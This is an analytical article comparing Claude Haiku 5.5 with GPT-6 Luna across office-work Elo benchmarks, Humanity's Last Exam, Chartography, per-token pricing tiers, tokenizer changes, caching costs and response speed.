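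The grading compares two models' submissions for the same task. Software removes the models' names, labels the submissions A and B at random, and sends them to one of three AI judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge also gets the task and the reference files. It receives documents as both text and images, so layout can affect its decision. Early comparisons pair each model with many others. Later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are the hardest to predict and therefore the most informative.

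Anthropic's figures very probably come from this process. Its launch table lists Sonnet 5.5 at 1840, close to its score of 1838 at max effort on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard. Calculating an Elo score also requires other models' submissions for comparison, which Artificial Analysis already has. The similar scores suggest that the table shows each model at its highest setting, so Luna's 1437 is probably a max-effort score too.

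### From verdicts to win rates

The Elo formula converts the gap between two ratings into an expected win rate, counting a tie as half a win:

Expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. On GDPval-AA, Haiku is rated 1620 and Luna 1437, a gap of 183 points. The formula 1 / (1 + 10^(−183/400)) gives Haiku about a 74% chance of beating Luna. The same calculation gives Haiku an 80% chance on AA-Briefcase.

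Artificial Analysis calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same formula in another form. Each model has a strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts. The current versions of both tests use a variant called Crowd-BT, which allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse submission. On the usual 400-point scale, 74% therefore estimates how often Haiku's work is better, and Haiku would win a smaller share of the actual verdicts. If a judge picked the worse submission 10% of the time, Haiku would win about 69% of the verdicts.

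Haiku's lead over Luna is large compared with the margin of error. The 15 highest-rated models on the GDPval-AA leaderboard have 95% confidence intervals of 18 to 27 points either way. If the intervals for Haiku and Luna are about 25 points either way, the gap between them is uncertain by about 35 points, and Haiku's expected win rate is between 70% and 78%. The comparison probably depends largely on how each model did against opponents they have both faced, because later matches favor models with similar ratings and these two are not close.

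A win rate also doesn't measure whether the work was good. Haiku can win a match when both stage plots leave out the accordion, and lose when a band could use either plot.

### What a score of 1000 means

A score of 1000 on GDPval-AA used to represent human performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) set that baseline when it introduced version 2 in June. On that scale, judges preferred the work of a model scoring above 1000 to a human expert's more often than not, as systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* explains.

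Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the scale in September to keep ratings stable as new models arrived. Version 2.1 fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max effort) at 1600 and fits every other rating around it. A score of 1000 now means 600 points below that model.

The human level may still be near 1000, but Claude Fable 5's absence from the current top 15 gives some reason to doubt it. The model led the June ranking with 1818, and the lowest score in the top 15 is now 1730. If Artificial Analysis still ranks it, its rating has fallen by at least 88 points although the model is the same, and the human level could have moved by a similar amount. The scores therefore don't show whether Haiku at medium effort (1277) or Haiku 4.5 (735) does better or worse than a professional. The comparison with DeepSeek is more reliable. At max effort, Haiku is 20 points above the anchor, which amounts to winning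 about 53% of the time.

### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase tasks belong to larger projects, unlike the standalone tasks in GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase with industry experts and keeps the scored tasks private, so Anthropic probably couldn't have produced the AA-Briefcase scores in its table without help.

The test has 91 tasks in four scenarios, each a business project that lasts several weeks. The agent must search thousands of files for what it needs, including emails, Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. It has up to 500 turns, twice as many as on GDPval-AA, and no internet access. The tasks in a project build on each other, but every model gets the same reference versions of the earlier work instead of continuing from its own, so its mistakes don't carry over to later tasks. This makes the scores easier to compare, but leaves out a real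 difficulty of long projects.

Artificial Analysis grades each task in three ways. The first is a rubric of pass-or-fail checks on whether the model followed the instructions, noticed requirements buried in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. The other two compare pairs of submissions, one on the quality of the analysis and the other on how professional the submissions look. Software converts the rubric results into simulated matches so that all three parts have Elo ratings, then combines the three ratings into one.

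Haiku's expected 80% is therefore a blend, not just how often a judge would prefer its work to Luna's. The simulated matches probably go to whichever model passed more checks. If so, passing one more check than the other model counts as much as passing ten more, and a model that is slightly but consistently more accurate could build a large lead.

AA-Briefcase assigns a score of 1000 to GPT-5.5 at medium effort. With a score of 1336, Luna would be expected to win 87% of matches against that model, and Haiku, with 1578, would be expected to win 97%. At a higher effort setting, GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models available in June. Small models have improved quickly at this kind of work.

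Sonnet 5.5 leads Haiku by about as much as Haiku leads Luna. It would win 78% of matches against Haiku on GDPval-AA and 80% on AA-Briefcase.

### How effort changes the result

量子位 reports Haiku 5.5's GDPval-AA scores at its lowest and highest effort settings, along with Haiku 4.5's score. The last column uses the Elo formula to compare each score with Luna's published 1437.

| Model and effort | Elo score | Cost per task | Expected win rate against Luna |
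|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, low | 1125 | $0.01 | 14% |
| Haiku 5.5, medium (default) | 1277 | about $0.04 (estimate) | 28% |
| Haiku 5.5, max | 1620 | $0.87 | 74% |
| Haiku 4.5, max | 735 | $0.24 | 2% |

Raising Haiku's setting from medium to max adds 343 points, almost twice its lead over Luna. If a customer expected the improvement in Anthropic's table and switched from Luna at its highest setting to Haiku at its default, they would probably get worse documents.

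That comparison is unfair to Haiku, though, if Luna's score is from max effort, because Luna would presumably also score lower with less effort. With both models at medium, Haiku would lead only if Luna fell more than 160 points below its published score. Haiku loses more than twice that. Larger Claude models lose between 26 and 96 points just from max to xhigh, with Sonnet 5.5 losing the most. So Haiku could well lead at medium too, but Anthropic's table has only one score for Luna, and OpenAI's models may depend less on long reasoning. Artificial Analysis found that the larger GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than almost any other model of similar ability. If Luna uses similarly few tokens, it might lose much less than Haiku does.

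Buyers may care more about which model does better for the same money. Between low and max effort, Haiku gains 495 points while its cost rises 87-fold, or about 77 points each time the cost doubles. If each doubling adds the same number of points, Haiku would cost about 4 cents a task at medium effort and would match Luna's 1437 at about 17 cents. Both estimates are rough because the $0.01 cost at low effort is rounded, and the second could be anywhere from 13 to 19 cents. Luna is the better value at that score if its run cost less than Haiku's would.

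Raising the effort setting also increases the cost more here than on OSWorld, where max cost about nine times as much as low. Max may still be worth the cost for a single document that someone will use. It costs 86 cents more than low, which is less than two minutes of work at $30 an hour, and the judges should prefer the max version about 95% of the time. Max would be hard to justify for thousands of routine summaries.

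### How cheaper tokens led to a higher bill

At max effort, Haiku 5.5 costs 3.6 times as much per task as Haiku 4.5, although its tokens cost a tenth as much for short prompts and half as much for long ones. If both models use the same mix of input and output, Haiku 5.5 must use between 7 and 36 times as many tokens, depending on how many of its prompts are long. Its new tokenizer produces 30% more tokens for the same text, but after adjusting for that, Haiku 5.5 still reads and writes roughly 6 to 28 times as much text.

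The main reason is probably the number of turns. A language model doesn't remember previous turns, so the harness sends it the whole history of the job each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second, and 420,000 in total over 20 turns. Over 120 turns, six times as many, it reads about 14.5 million tokens, almost 35 times as much.

Haiku's prices make long jobs even more expensive. Anthropic charges five times as much per token for prompts over 100,000 tokens, according to its product page. In the example, the prompt passes that length after 50 turns, and the input for 120 turns costs nearly 150 times as much as the input for 20. Discounts for text that the provider has already processed would reduce both bills. Stirrup shortens the history by asking the model for a summary, but only once the prompt reaches 70% of the maximum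 length the model can read at once. For Haiku 5.5 that is about 700,000 tokens, so a job can continue for a long time at the higher rates.

A sixfold increase in turns is realistic, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns on GDPval-AA at max effort as at low. At max effort, it also took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6 on the two office-work tests. Artificial Analysis expected Sonnet 5 to cost more per task than Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 is a larger model with more expensive tokens.

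Upgrading from Haiku 4.5 doesn't have to cost more. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 costs about 1/24 as much per task as Haiku 4.5 does at max effort, and it would still win about 90% of their matches.

### Whether to trust the AI judges

Human experts would be slow and expensive judges for so many comparisons, but AI judges have known weaknesses. They may favor the first answer they read, the longer answer, or writing that resembles their own.

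The order of the submissions can change a judge's verdict. In April 2026, Doroshenko's newsletter of AI test results listed a test of 27 models as judges. Even the best one changed its verdict in 19.8% of cases when the two answers were swapped. Artificial Analysis handles this fairly well by assigning the A and B labels at random, so a bias toward the first answer helps and harms every model about equally. The bias still makes the verdicts less informative, but it doesn't favor Haiku over Luna.

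Favoritism toward a judge's own family is harder to remove, because a model may recognize a familiar style without seeing a name. The first version of GDPval-AA had only one judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Artificial Analysis reportedly tested for this bias. The current panel has one judge each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any biases toward Haiku and Luna should partly cancel out. Favoritism also probably can't account for the whole lead. If Claude Opus 5 judged a third of the matches between the two and chose Haiku every time, the other judges would still have to choose Haiku 61% of the time for it to win 74% overall.

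Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel of three judge models in a legal test that it runs with the AI company Harvey, and found minimal bias toward their own model families. But those were different models, and they marked documents against a list of criteria instead of choosing between two documents, so the result is only moderately reassuring.

The safeguards do least about length, since random labels and a mixed panel don't help if all three judges prefer longer documents.

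## Exam questions and charts: Humanity's Last Exam and Chartography

Humanity's Last Exam and Chartography have fixed correct answers, so a longer or better-looking response doesn't score higher. Chartography tests how well a model reads professional charts. Haiku 5.5 scored 46.4% on it, and Luna scored 29.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which asks very hard academic questions, Haiku scored 45.9% without tools and 57.4% with them. Anthropic's table has no Luna score for this exam, so it only allows a comparison with other Claude models.

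### How experts built the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025 because older tests had become too easy. Language models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper.

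Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, competing for shares of a $500,000 prize fund (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Each question had to have one correct answer that was short and easy to check. One published example asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

The organizers first tested each question on several leading models of the time and rejected any that these models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this test. Specialists with graduate degrees reviewed these questions and suggested improvements, and a second round of review determined the final set.

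Scale AI also removed questions that a web search could easily answer. It used models with search tools to find likely cases, checked those by hand, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve. The finished exam has 2,500 questions.

A model taking the exam writes an explanation, a final answer and a confidence percentage. A second model, o3-mini in the original tests, compares the final answer with the official one and marks it right or wrong. It accepts equivalent answers, such as a fraction instead of a decimal. Checking an answer against an official one is much easier than deciding which of two stage plots is better, so the choice of judge should matter less than it does on GDPval-AA.

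The confidence figures let readers measure how often a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Anthropic's table gives only the share of correct answers, which is less helpful to customers deciding when to double-check.

### What tools add

Haiku 4.5 scored 10.2% without tools and 18.7% with them, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 56.9% and 64.5%. On an exam of 2,500 questions, chance can move a score by about 2 points either way, so Haiku 5.5 is clearly better than Haiku 4.5 and clearly worse than Sonnet 5.5.

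Tools help Haiku 5.5 more than they help Sonnet, narrowing the gap between them from 11.0 points to 7.1. This is partly because Haiku 5.5 has more wrong answers to fix, but its gain is also slightly larger as a share of the questions each model missed without tools, at 21% to Sonnet's 18%. A small model probably remembers fewer obscure facts, and a search can supply some of the missing ones. Haiku 4.5 gains only 9% by the same measure, so tools don't help much if the model can't work out what to do with the results.

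The scores with tools are a little less trustworthy because the questions are public, and people can post answers that were not online when Scale AI checked. A model with web access could find an official answer unless the tester blocks those pages. This matters less for comparing Haiku with Sonnet, since Anthropic presumably tested both the same way.

### Wrong answers in the exam

Some of the official answers are wrong, and the way the organizers filtered questions made this more likely. A question with a wrong official answer looks very hard because the filter counts even a correct response as a failure.

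If 20 of every 1,000 submitted questions had wrong official answers and the models correctly answered 80% of the other 980, the filter would let through all 20 faulty questions but only 196 sound ones. The faulty share would rise from 2% to 9%. Human reviewers could catch some of these errors, but they didn't have to fully check an author's explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, estimated that published research directly contradicts the official answers to 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of its examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. In bulk it would probably be a solid, and it may not behave like a noble gas.

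Phan and colleagues replied with lower estimates in a later version of their paper. In a review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with the official answer about 18% of the time. For the whole public exam, they estimated a rate of 15.4%. They consider this similar to the rates for other well-known tests, and point out that experts often disagree with each other in fields such as medicine.

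Another group of reviewers, who combined expert judgment with checks by AI models, was stricter. They accepted 641 of the 2,500 questions as written and approved another 1,170 after revising them. A question could fail because of its wording as well as a wrong answer, so these figures don't show how many of the official answers were wrong.

Errors like these lower every model's score and make the gaps between models look a little smaller. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong and no model matches them, a perfect model would score 84.6%. Haiku's 45.9% would then mean that it got 54% of the questions with valid official answers right, and Sonnet's 56.9% would mean 67%. The gap would be 13 points instead of 11.

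### HLE-Diamond and Luna's missing score

The exam's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) added it to its composite index of model ability on 27 October. Opus 5.5 scored highest with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Fable 5.1 with 60%. Opus and Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but Opus got 58% of the knowledge questions right and Astra got 50%.

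Artificial Analysis did not give a score for Luna in that announcement. It must have a score for Haiku 5.5, because it ranks that model in the index, and it probably has one for Luna too. Comparing the two scores would be fair if both models ran at similar effort, because Artificial Analysis gives every model the same official instructions, no tools and one attempt per question. It uses the older GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, but this is only a small concern because the judge just has to match each response to an official answer.

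However, a Luna score from Artificial Analysis would not be comparable with Haiku's 45.9%, because the questions are different. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two versions of the exam, and Anthropic probably used a third, the full set.

| Version of the exam | Questions | Questions with images | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exam | 2,500 | 342 | Anthropic (probably) |
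| Text-only questions | 2,158 | 0 | Artificial Analysis, in its earlier index |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 272 | Artificial Analysis, since 27 October |

Images appear in 27% of HLE-Diamond questions, compared with 14% in the full exam, so a model that reads images badly would lose more on the newer set. But removing faulty questions should raise scores.

A score from OpenAI would help only if OpenAI had used the full exam and stated whether Luna had tools, because tools could easily raise a score by more than the real difference between the two models.

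Haiku would probably beat Luna on the exam, given its leads elsewhere, but this is a guess. The exam depends more on memorized facts than office work or coding does. Haiku's chances are better if Luna shares Astra's relative weakness on knowledge questions, but a small model may not have the same strengths and weaknesses as a much larger one from the same company.

### Reading a professional chart

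Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, made Chartography because models had nearly mastered the older chart tests. Those tests mostly involve reading values from simple bar, line and pie charts. Chartography uses specialized charts, such as cancer doctors' survival curves, structural engineers' wind maps and traders' price charts. A professional who works with such charts wrote each question, and other experts checked it.

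One public question is about a riprap apron, a bed of loose stone that keeps water leaving a pipe from washing away the soil. The pipe is 48 inches across and carries 73 cubic feet of water per second. The model has to find the apron's minimum width at its downstream end. The correct answer is 30 feet.

The model has to pick out the curve for the right pipe and find the flow on the chart before it can calculate anything. The answer may also depend on a rule that the chart doesn't state. In what appears to be the same question, the flow is below the curve's range, and engineers in that case use the lowest value plotted. Surge AI found that none of the models followed this rule. Most extended the curve beyond its end, and one made up an unrelated formula.

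Each question also has its own range of accepted answers. For the apron, the range is 29 to 31 feet. Another question asks for the height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile, meaning that half of girls her age are shorter. The answer is 100.5 cm, and only 100 to 101 cm counts as correct. Some older tests accept any answer within a fixed percentage. A 5% margin here would allow about 95.5 to 105.5 cm, which is wide enough to include readings from the wrong curve.

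### Haiku's lead on charts

According to Surge AI, models often choose the right curve and formula but get the wrong answer because they misread one value. Small differences in reading accuracy can therefore lead to large differences in score. Suppose every question requires three independent readings, all correct. The second column below shows how often each model would have to read a value correctly to get its actual score.

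| Model | Chartography score | Accuracy per reading, if each question needs three |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 61.6% | 85% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 46.4% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.1% | 66% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6.4% | 40% |

On this assumption, Haiku 5.5's 17.3-point lead over Luna comes from an advantage of about 11 points on each reading. The percentages are only illustrative, because real questions vary in how many readings they need and some depend on knowing a convention.

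The lead is probably too large to be chance. Even if the test had only 100 questions, the lead would be about two and a half times its standard error.

Anthropic could have copied Luna's score from Surge AI's leaderboard or measured it with the questions and scripts that Surge AI publishes. Either way, test conditions should matter less here than on OSWorld or Terminal-Bench, because the models had no tools and the harness had no long sequence of actions to manage. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, but these two models came out so close together that neither company had much more time than the other to collect them.

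Effort may also matter less for charts than for office work. Surge AI found that extra reasoning didn't reliably improve scores, because a model that misreads a chart at the start tends to keep the wrong value however long it reasons. Leaving Haiku at medium effort may therefore reduce its accuracy on charts relatively little, but Anthropic's table can't confirm this because it has only one Chartography score for each model.

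When Surge AI introduced the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model from OpenAI's previous generation, scored highest, with 45% at max effort. Most others scored between 10% and 40%. Haiku now roughly matches that top score at a small model's price, but still gets more than half of the questions wrong. Its mistakes may be hard to notice, since the reasoning around a misread value can look sound. A company that has the numbers behind a chart would do better to give Haiku those instead of the picture.

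## What the same job costs on each model

Haiku 5.5 and Luna cost the same for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length, Haiku costs five times as much as Luna. Luna's price goes up at 272,000 tokens, and from there Haiku costs about two and a half times as much. These ratios assume that both models use the same number of tokens for the same job, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

### The price lists

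These are the standard prices in dollars per million tokens, from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the price list published by OpenAI.

| | Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 | Haiku 5.5, over 100,000 | Luna, up to 272,000 | Luna, over 272,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Output | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Cache read | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Cache write | $0.125 | $0.625 | $0.125 | $0.25 |
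| Batch input | $0.05 | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
| Batch output | $0.25 | $1.25 | $0.25 | $0.375 |

The cache rows apply when a customer sends the same text repeatedly, such as a staff handbook that accompanies every question. The provider charges a quarter more than the normal input price to store the processed text (the cache write), then a tenth of the normal price each time the customer sends it again (the cache read). Anthropic stores the text for five minutes at that write price, or for an hour at twice the normal input price. Five-minute storage pays for itself after one read, and one-hour storage after two.

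Both companies offer batch processing at half the standard input and output prices for work that can wait, so if a job costs the same on both models at standard prices, it also costs the same at batch prices.

The higher prices apply to the whole request, including the tokens below the threshold. Anthropic states this for Haiku, and OpenAI's rule for GPT-6 Luna is almost certainly the same. *GPT-5.6 Luna*, OpenAI's reference page for the previous Luna, states that once the prompt passes 272,000 tokens, the input price doubles and the output price is multiplied by 1.5 "for the full request". GPT-6 Luna's two sets of prices differ by exactly those multiples. *GPT-6 Astra* gives the same threshold for OpenAI's largest model.

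Both companies add 10% for keeping processing in a particular region, such as the United States in Anthropic's case. Both charge $10 per thousand web searches, so each search costs one cent, the same as 100,000 input tokens on either model.

### Three requests

A request costs the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. With 150,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, a request to Haiku costs 7.5 cents for input and 0.5 cents for output. The same request to Luna costs 1.5 cents for input and 0.1 cents for output.

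| Tokens in | Tokens out | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku's cost relative to Luna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1,000 | $0.0025 | $0.0025 | the same |
| 150,000 | 2,000 | $0.080 | $0.016 | 5 times |
| 300,000 | 2,000 | $0.155 | $0.0615 | 2.5 times |

All three rows assume equal token counts and no caching. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000. The first request could therefore hold about eight web pages, and one paper of that size would trigger Haiku's higher prices.

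With 2,000 tokens of output, a prompt of exactly 100,000 tokens costs 1.1 cents on Haiku, and one more prompt token raises the cost to 5.5 cents. Luna's cost roughly doubles at its own threshold, from 2.8 to 5.6 cents.

Customers can sometimes avoid the higher price by splitting a long document. Aleinikov (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5 vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Opus 5.5*, calculated that splitting a 150,000-token document into two parts makes a summary about 4.7 times cheaper on Haiku. The table's prices give the same ratio, with the total falling from 8.0 cents to 1.7 cents if each half gets its own 2,000-token summary. Splitting works well for summarizing and extracting facts, but badly when the model has to compare passages far apart, such as a definition at the start of a contract and an exception near the end.

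Haiku's extra cost on a long prompt matters mainly at high volume. A million requests of the second kind would cost $80,000 on Haiku and $16,000 on Luna. For a single request the difference is 6.4 cents, the price of about eight seconds of work at $30 an hour, so Haiku is cheaper overall if its answer saves someone that much checking.

### Why equal prices can give unequal bills

Reasoning is billed as output, which costs five times as much as input on short prompts. Suppose both models read 20,000 tokens and write a 1,000-token answer, but Haiku first reasons for 4,000 tokens and Luna doesn't reason. Luna's request costs 0.25 cents and Haiku's costs 0.45 cents, or 80% more. On another task, Luna could just as easily reason more than Haiku and cost more.

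Costs can be much higher at high effort. Haiku's max-effort drawing of a pelican cost 3.4 cents, more than 13 times as much as the first request in the table. The same amount of output after a prompt of over 100,000 tokens would cost 17 cents. A cost comparison of the two models should therefore use the total cost of a finished task, which the OSWorld and office-work results give for Haiku.

### Long jobs and cached text

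Caching lowers the cost of a long prompt, but Anthropic still counts cached tokens toward the prompt's length, so a request with 99,000 cached tokens and 2,000 new ones exceeds the threshold. Anthropic prices each request separately, so earlier requests in the same job that were below the threshold keep the lower price.

This matters most for agents, whose prompts grow with every turn. In the earlier example, an agent adds 2,000 tokens a turn for 120 turns, so its prompt reaches 240,000 tokens, still below Luna's threshold. The table gives the input cost of the whole job, with and without two ways of saving money.

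| How the agent handles its history | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Sends everything again at full price | $6.24 | $1.45 |
| Uses the cache | $0.72 | $0.17 |
| Starts again from a summary every 40 turns | $0.55 | $0.55 |
| Uses both | $0.09 | $0.09 |

The last two rows assume summaries of 5,000 tokens each and include the cost of writing them. Caching saves almost 90% on either model but leaves Haiku about four times as expensive as Luna. Summarizing keeps every prompt below 100,000 tokens, so the two models cost the same again. Anthropic recommends Haiku for this kind of summarizing, which developers call compaction. But the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out, which could include a requirement that someone mentioned only once.

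Long prompts also reduce Haiku's price advantage over Sonnet 5.5, whose prices don't depend on length. Haiku's input costs a twentieth of Sonnet's for short prompts but a quarter for long ones. The advantage is smaller for cache reads, which cost a tenth of Sonnet's for short prompts and half for long ones, partly because Anthropic halved Sonnet's cache-read price on the day it released Haiku 5.5, as Riley reports. Using Haiku for an agent that mostly rereads a long cached history therefore saves much less than the headline prices suggest.

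### The new tokenizer

The same text uses more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5. Claude Platform Docs estimates the increase at 30%, and Willison measured 25%. These figures are compatible, since Anthropic notes that the increase depends on the content.

A customer moving from Haiku 4.5 pays for those extra tokens, which can also push a prompt over the threshold. A prompt of 80,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5 becomes 104,000 on Haiku 5.5. The table shows the effect on input cost, using Anthropic's figure of 30% more tokens.

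| Tokens on Haiku 4.5 | Tokens on Haiku 5.5 | Cost on Haiku 4.5 | Cost on Haiku 5.5 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65,000 | $0.050 | $0.0065 | 87% |
| 80,000 | 104,000 | $0.080 | $0.052 | 35% |
| 150,000 | 195,000 | $0.150 | $0.0975 | 35% |

With Willison's 25%, the 80,000-token prompt would come to exactly 100,000 tokens and still get the lower price, so it would cost 1 cent instead of 5.2 cents. A customer whose prompts are around this length can't predict the bill from an average and would need to count the tokens in some real examples. Anthropic lets customers estimate the count before they send a request.

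At a 30% increase, the threshold equals about 77,000 tokens on Haiku 4.5. Instructions and tool descriptions also count toward it. Anthropic's standard set of browser tools, for instance, adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

Both figures are relative to Haiku 4.5, so neither shows how Haiku 5.5 compares with Luna. OpenAI's tokenizer could produce more or fewer tokens than Anthropic's for the same text, and the difference probably varies between English prose, code and other languages. If, hypothetically, a text came to 20% more tokens on Haiku than on Luna, a short request would cost 20% more on Haiku despite the identical prices. The difference would be far greater near the threshold, where a document of 90,000 tokens on Luna would be 108,000 on Haiku and cost 5.4 cents to read instead of 0.9. Customers can find the real figure for their own documents by sending the same text to both models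 and comparing the token counts on the bills.

### How a 90% price cut becomes a 75% saving

On Haiku 4.5, a million tokens cost $1 as input or $5 as output, however long the prompt is. Haiku 5.5 is therefore 90% cheaper per token for short prompts and 50% cheaper for long ones. Anthropic puts the average saving at 75%. According to Riley, the company said that about 90% of requests to Haiku 4.5 had prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and that the 75% figure accounts for the new tokenizer.

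If nine requests in ten get the 90% discount and the tenth gets the 50% discount, the average saving per request is 86%, not 75%. Accounting for the tokenizer lowers the two savings to 87% and 35%, and the average to 82%.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the size of the long requests. Each one contains more than 100,000 tokens, so a tenth of the requests accounts for much more than a tenth of the spending. If long requests made up 23% of what customers spent on Haiku 4.5, the overall saving would be:

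0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 35% = 75%

That share is plausible, though it would have to be higher if the tokenizer added less than 30% in practice, reaching about 38% if it added nothing. Anthropic's three figures are therefore consistent if the 75% refers to total spending.

Few customers will save exactly 75%. One who sends only short prompts should save about 87%, and one who sends only long prompts about 35%. Prompts between roughly 77,000 and 100,000 tokens on the old count seem to qualify for the 90% cut but get the smaller saving. These figures assume that Haiku 5.5 does the same amount of work as Haiku 4.5. At max effort it does far more, which is why it cost more per task on GDPval-AA.

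### How the prices fell

Luna became cheap before Haiku did. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the price of the previous Luna fell by roughly 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. It must have cost about $1 and $6 before, close to Haiku 4.5's price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* dates the new prices to 30 July. Axios linked the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to cheaper Chinese models, which customers can download and run themselves.

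The second price cut came with GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Franzen (2026) calculated in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that it was 50% cheaper than its predecessor for input and 58.3% cheaper for output. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to running its models and caching text more efficiently. After the cut, Haiku 4.5 cost ten times as much as GPT-6 Luna, its main rival.

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 fifteen days later at exactly Luna's short-prompt prices, so it very probably set the price with Luna in mind. But the release itself was not a response to Luna. Rijo reports that when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, about an hour before Luna came out, it said a new Haiku would follow within weeks.

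The price of input on each company's cheapest current model fell by about 90% in ten weeks. OpenAI lowered its price in two steps and Anthropic in one. Charging more for long prompts may have let Anthropic afford to match Luna's price on short ones, which make up most of Haiku's requests, but Anthropic's costs are not public.

Anthropic's price list still showed Haiku's launch prices in November, after the company had released Fable 5.2 at a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Luna's prices were also unchanged on 7 October, when Willison compared it with Haiku, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Franzen that they were permanent, not introductory. OpenAI could still lower them, and has cut the price of its cheapest model twice since July.

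## How fast the models answer

Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's fastest model at standard speed, but that ranking doesn't include Luna. A model that starts and writes quickly can still finish late if it writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer.

### Three measures of speed

Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of text. First the request travels to the provider, where it may queue behind others. The model then reads the whole prompt, so longer prompts usually mean a longer wait.

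Output speed is the number of tokens a model produces per second once its output begins. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* measures it from the arrival of the first chunk of text, so its figures leave out the initial wait.

The time to finish combines the two. For a single request:

Time to finish = time to first token + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / output speed

Suppose Haiku 5.5 writes 200 tokens a second, another model writes 100, and both start after half a second. If neither reasons, Haiku finishes a 1,000-token answer in 5.5 seconds and the other model in 10.5. If Haiku first reasons for 4,000 tokens and the other model still doesn't reason, Haiku finishes in 25.5 seconds, 15 seconds after the other model.

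The older Haiku 4.5, which can answer with or without reasoning, shows how large this effect is. Vercel, a cloud company that routes its customers' requests to many models, lists a typical time to first token of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for it. Artificial Analysis tested the model with reasoning on and measured a wait of 18.42 seconds on Anthropic's own service before the first token of the actual answer. At the model's speed of about 95 tokens a second, that is long enough for roughly 1,750 tokens of reasoning.

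A provider that generates text faster can still finish an answer later than another provider running the same model. In those tests, Amazon ran Haiku 4.5 at 139.2 tokens a second, the highest speed of four providers, but took 21.35 seconds to begin the answer, the longest wait of the four. Google ran it at 111.3 tokens a second and began after 15.01 seconds. On those figures, Google would finish before Amazon for any answer shorter than about 3,500 tokens.

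Which measure of speed matters depends on the job. When a chat window shows text as it arrives, the customer mainly notices the wait before the first word of the answer, because all of these models write far faster than most people read, which is about four words a second. The same is true of voice agents and live support, which Anthropic recommends as uses for Haiku 5.5 on its product page. Output speed still matters there, but mostly because it determines how long the reasoning takes.

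An agent has to wait for the model's first token at every turn. An average OSWorld task takes about 318 tool calls. With one call per turn, a half-second wait adds up to under 3 minutes per task, and a two-second wait to more than 10. Loading pages and running commands takes additional time, which a faster model can't reduce.

### Anthropic's claim and its customers' results

In its launch announcement, Anthropic calls Haiku 5.5 "our fastest model to date". The claim applies to standard speed. The larger Opus model is faster than Haiku when Opus runs in Fast Mode, an option that speeds up its answers.

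Claude Platform Docs ranks the four current models by latency (delay) but gives no times in seconds. Haiku 5.5 is "Fastest", Sonnet 5.5 "Fast", Opus 5.5 "Moderate" and Fable 5.1 "Slower". The ranking doesn't specify an effort level. Haiku at max effort could easily take longer on a job than Sonnet at low effort, since Haiku might write many times as much.

Asana, a customer that makes project management software, ran Haiku 5.5 through its tests for an agent called AI Teammates. According to Riley, tasks took more than 30% less time than with Asana's current model, and the model's part of each turn was up to 2.5 times faster.

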